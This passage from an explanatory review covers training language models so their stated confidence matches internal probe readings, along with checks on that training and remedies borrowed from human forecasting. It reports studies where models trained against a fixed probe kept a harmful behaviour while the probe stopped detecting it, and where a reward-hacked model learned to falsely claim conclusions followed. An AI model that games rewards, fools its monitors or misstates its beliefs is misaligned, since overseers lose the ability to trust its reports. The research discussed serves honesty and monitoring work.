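A follow-up study, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), replaced the ten samples with a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right, then fine-tuned the model to state the probe's estimate. The study covered eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, their average stated confidence was about 95–99%, while probes on seven of the eight had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88.

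After training, the stated confidence of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters recovered 91–115% of the probe's discrimination. Across six training runs per model, the AUROC averaged 0.836 for a Llama model, 0.801 for a Qwen model and 0.771 for a Mistral model, with little variation between runs. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version of the training closed 66% of the gap. That figure comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible confidence tokens, so a user who saw only the written number wouldn't get the same benefit.

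The study interprets the original problem as one of routing, in which the model has the information internally but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it. Copying activations at the position where the model states its confidence raised or lowered that confidence and left 83% of answers unchanged. Copying them in the middle of the question did no better than chance. These results fit the routing explanation, as does Miao and Ungar's success in steering stated confidence without training.

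The recovery figures measure how well stated confidence ranks answers, not how well it is calibrated. The study achieved a low calibration error (an ECE of 0.042) by rescaling the confidence afterward. Recovery above 100% means that stated confidence sometimes ranked answers better than the probe it had learned from, so the model wasn't simply repeating the probe's readings. Because the probe's labels mark answers as right or wrong, its readings in the worked example may be closer to 60% than to 70%. The training makes stated confidence more informative, but we don't know how much of the improvement comes from closing a reporting gap.

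This kind of training should also help less when the probe ranks answers no better than the model's stated probabilities do. That was the case for Eternis-Forecaster 8B and Sarfati and colleagues' probe, so training a model like it might do little more than rescale its stated probabilities.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, also used a probe as a teacher but left the language model unchanged. The teacher uses the model's activations after it has answered to estimate the chance that the answer is right. A second, equally simple predictor learns to reproduce that estimate from the activations before the model answers. It can then estimate confidence without waiting for the answer, whereas using the teacher takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation.

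Kale tested this on nine datasets and five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table compares AUROC for the new predictor, the teacher, and a probe trained directly on the activations before the answer.

| Subject | Direct probe, before the answer | Predictor trained by the teacher | Teacher, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
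| Math | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On factual questions, the ECE also fell from 0.161 to 0.133, compared with 0.104 for the teacher. The teacher may help partly because its estimates are less noisy than outcomes. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is labeled either right or wrong, while the teacher can assign it a probability of 60%.

The predictor worked on new datasets in the same subject but much less well in other subjects. Kale reports that it beat a direct probe even with 25 training examples. That comparison overstates the predictor's advantage, because the teacher had already learned from the full training set of about a thousand labeled answers.

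Kale's method can't reduce a reporting gap, because it doesn't change the model's outputs. The method supplies a second number, which a developer could use to decide when the model should search for information or hand over a question.

### When the measure becomes the target

The main objection to training on an internal signal is that the signal may stop measuring what it measured before. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Suppose the model in the example states 90% while a probe reads 70%, and training rewards the model for stating a number close to the probe's reading. Training can close the gap by lowering the stated number to 70% or by shifting the model's activations until the probe reads 90%. In the second case, the model may still believe 70%.

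*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to satisfy a fixed probe for harmful behavior. The probe soon stopped detecting the behavior, but the behavior continued. Updating the probe as the model changed led to better behavior. With updated probes for dishonesty, Qwen3-14B's honesty on MASK rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its general abilities hardly changed. New probes fitted afterward still separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. The MASK scores are the more important result because they don't depend on any probe.

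How training uses the probe also seems to matter. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a probe to choose which of a small model's answers training should favor. Other probes not used in training still detected toxic answers with an AUROC of 0.938, and newly fitted ones had an AUROC of 0.926. When they used a program that read only the text to choose the answers, the figures were 0.866 and 0.770. When training instead adjusted the activations directly to lower the probe's reading, the probe lost a little accuracy, though new probes recovered most of it. These results come from one training run per method and concern toxicity, not confidence.

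In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correcting its own factual errors. The reward came from probes on an unchanged copy of the original model that read the new text, so the trained model could affect its reward only through what it wrote. The whole system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. The probes also measure how the original model represents the text, and the trained model may come to believe something else.

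A probe can lose its scale even when it plays no part in training. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. The model received a reward for claiming "it follows" even without a proof, but it received one for "it doesn't follow" only if it gave a list that a program could check. If the model produces a valid list 77% of the time, honesty earns more reward on average only when the reward for a valid list is at least 1.3 times the reward for the unproved claim. When the ratio was well below 1.3, the model learned to say "it follows" almost every time.

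A probe fitted before this training could still separate the two kinds of problem. But at its original cutoff, it now classified 55–98% of the problems where the conclusion didn't follow as ones where it did, matching the model's false answers. The activations had shifted toward the reported answer but still distinguished true from false. A similar shift could mislead the experiment proposed earlier, which uses a fixed probe to test whether a confidence bonus has changed a belief. If the probe's output rises from 70% to 80%, the belief may have changed, or the activations may have shifted without a change in belief.

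*Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on a model's first answer in a conversation and tracked the probe's reading after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer the model kept, so the probe may partly measure commitment to an answer rather than belief that the answer is true.

### Checks outside the training

One reply to the objection is to keep some probes out of training and check whether they still agree with the one used in training. If the training probe reads 90% and the others still read 70%, the model has probably learned to satisfy one probe. But all the readings could shift together, for example if the activations moved along a direction the probes share. New probes fitted after training avoid that problem, but they show only what information remains in the activations, not whether the belief has stayed the same.

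Decisions provide a more independent check, as long as training hasn't rewarded them too. After training, researchers could offer the model the same 80-cent ticket that distinguished Ines from Paul. If the model states a probability of 90% but declines the ticket, its belief is probably still lower than 90%, regardless of the probe's reading.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* offers some support for this approach. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained only to choose between answering a question and delegating it, its stated confidence also better tracked the uncertainty measured in a separate attempt at the answer. Changing the relevant activations changed the stated confidence but mostly did not affect accuracy. If training on decisions improves reports, decisions and reports probably draw on some of the same information.

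In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), a small Llama model trained to state its confidence wrote longer answers to math problems and checked its work more often when its stated confidence was low. This suggests that the stated confidence is connected to how the model solves problems, though harder problems could produce both the low confidence and the extra checking.

### Do the human remedies work on models?

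Fixed scoring rules have the clearest working counterpart in language models. Training a model with a proper scoring rule makes its stated probabilities more accurate, often by a large margin. But a rule that would lead Nora to report her belief trains a model to report how often the events happen, so the model's stated probabilities can still differ from what it internally represents.

Anonymity made stock analysts less optimistic, but no equivalent is yet known to work for language models. Telling a model that nobody will judge its answer may not help, because a habit learned in training needn't depend on who is listening. Making the reward independent of stated confidence is closer to what anonymity does for people. But rewards based only on whether the answer is right already do this, and Damani and colleagues' model still stated near-certainty after training with them.

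Correcting reports after the fact works well on familiar questions. It may be easier with a model than with a person, because Nora shades her forecasts further once her clients start correcting her, while a model whose training has ended can't adjust to its readers. The correction fails when the questions become harder or the developer retrains the model. It also recovers only the probability that outcomes support, which can differ from the model's belief. In the example, a reader with a long record would learn to subtract 30 points. Recovering the model's belief requires subtracting 20, but a reader can't learn that from outcomes.

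Training a model on consistency or on a probe has no close human equivalent, because Paul's clients can't read his beliefs or ask him the same question a hundred times without his remembering. Of these remedies, only this training directly targets the reporting gap, and it depends the most on measuring the belief correctly.
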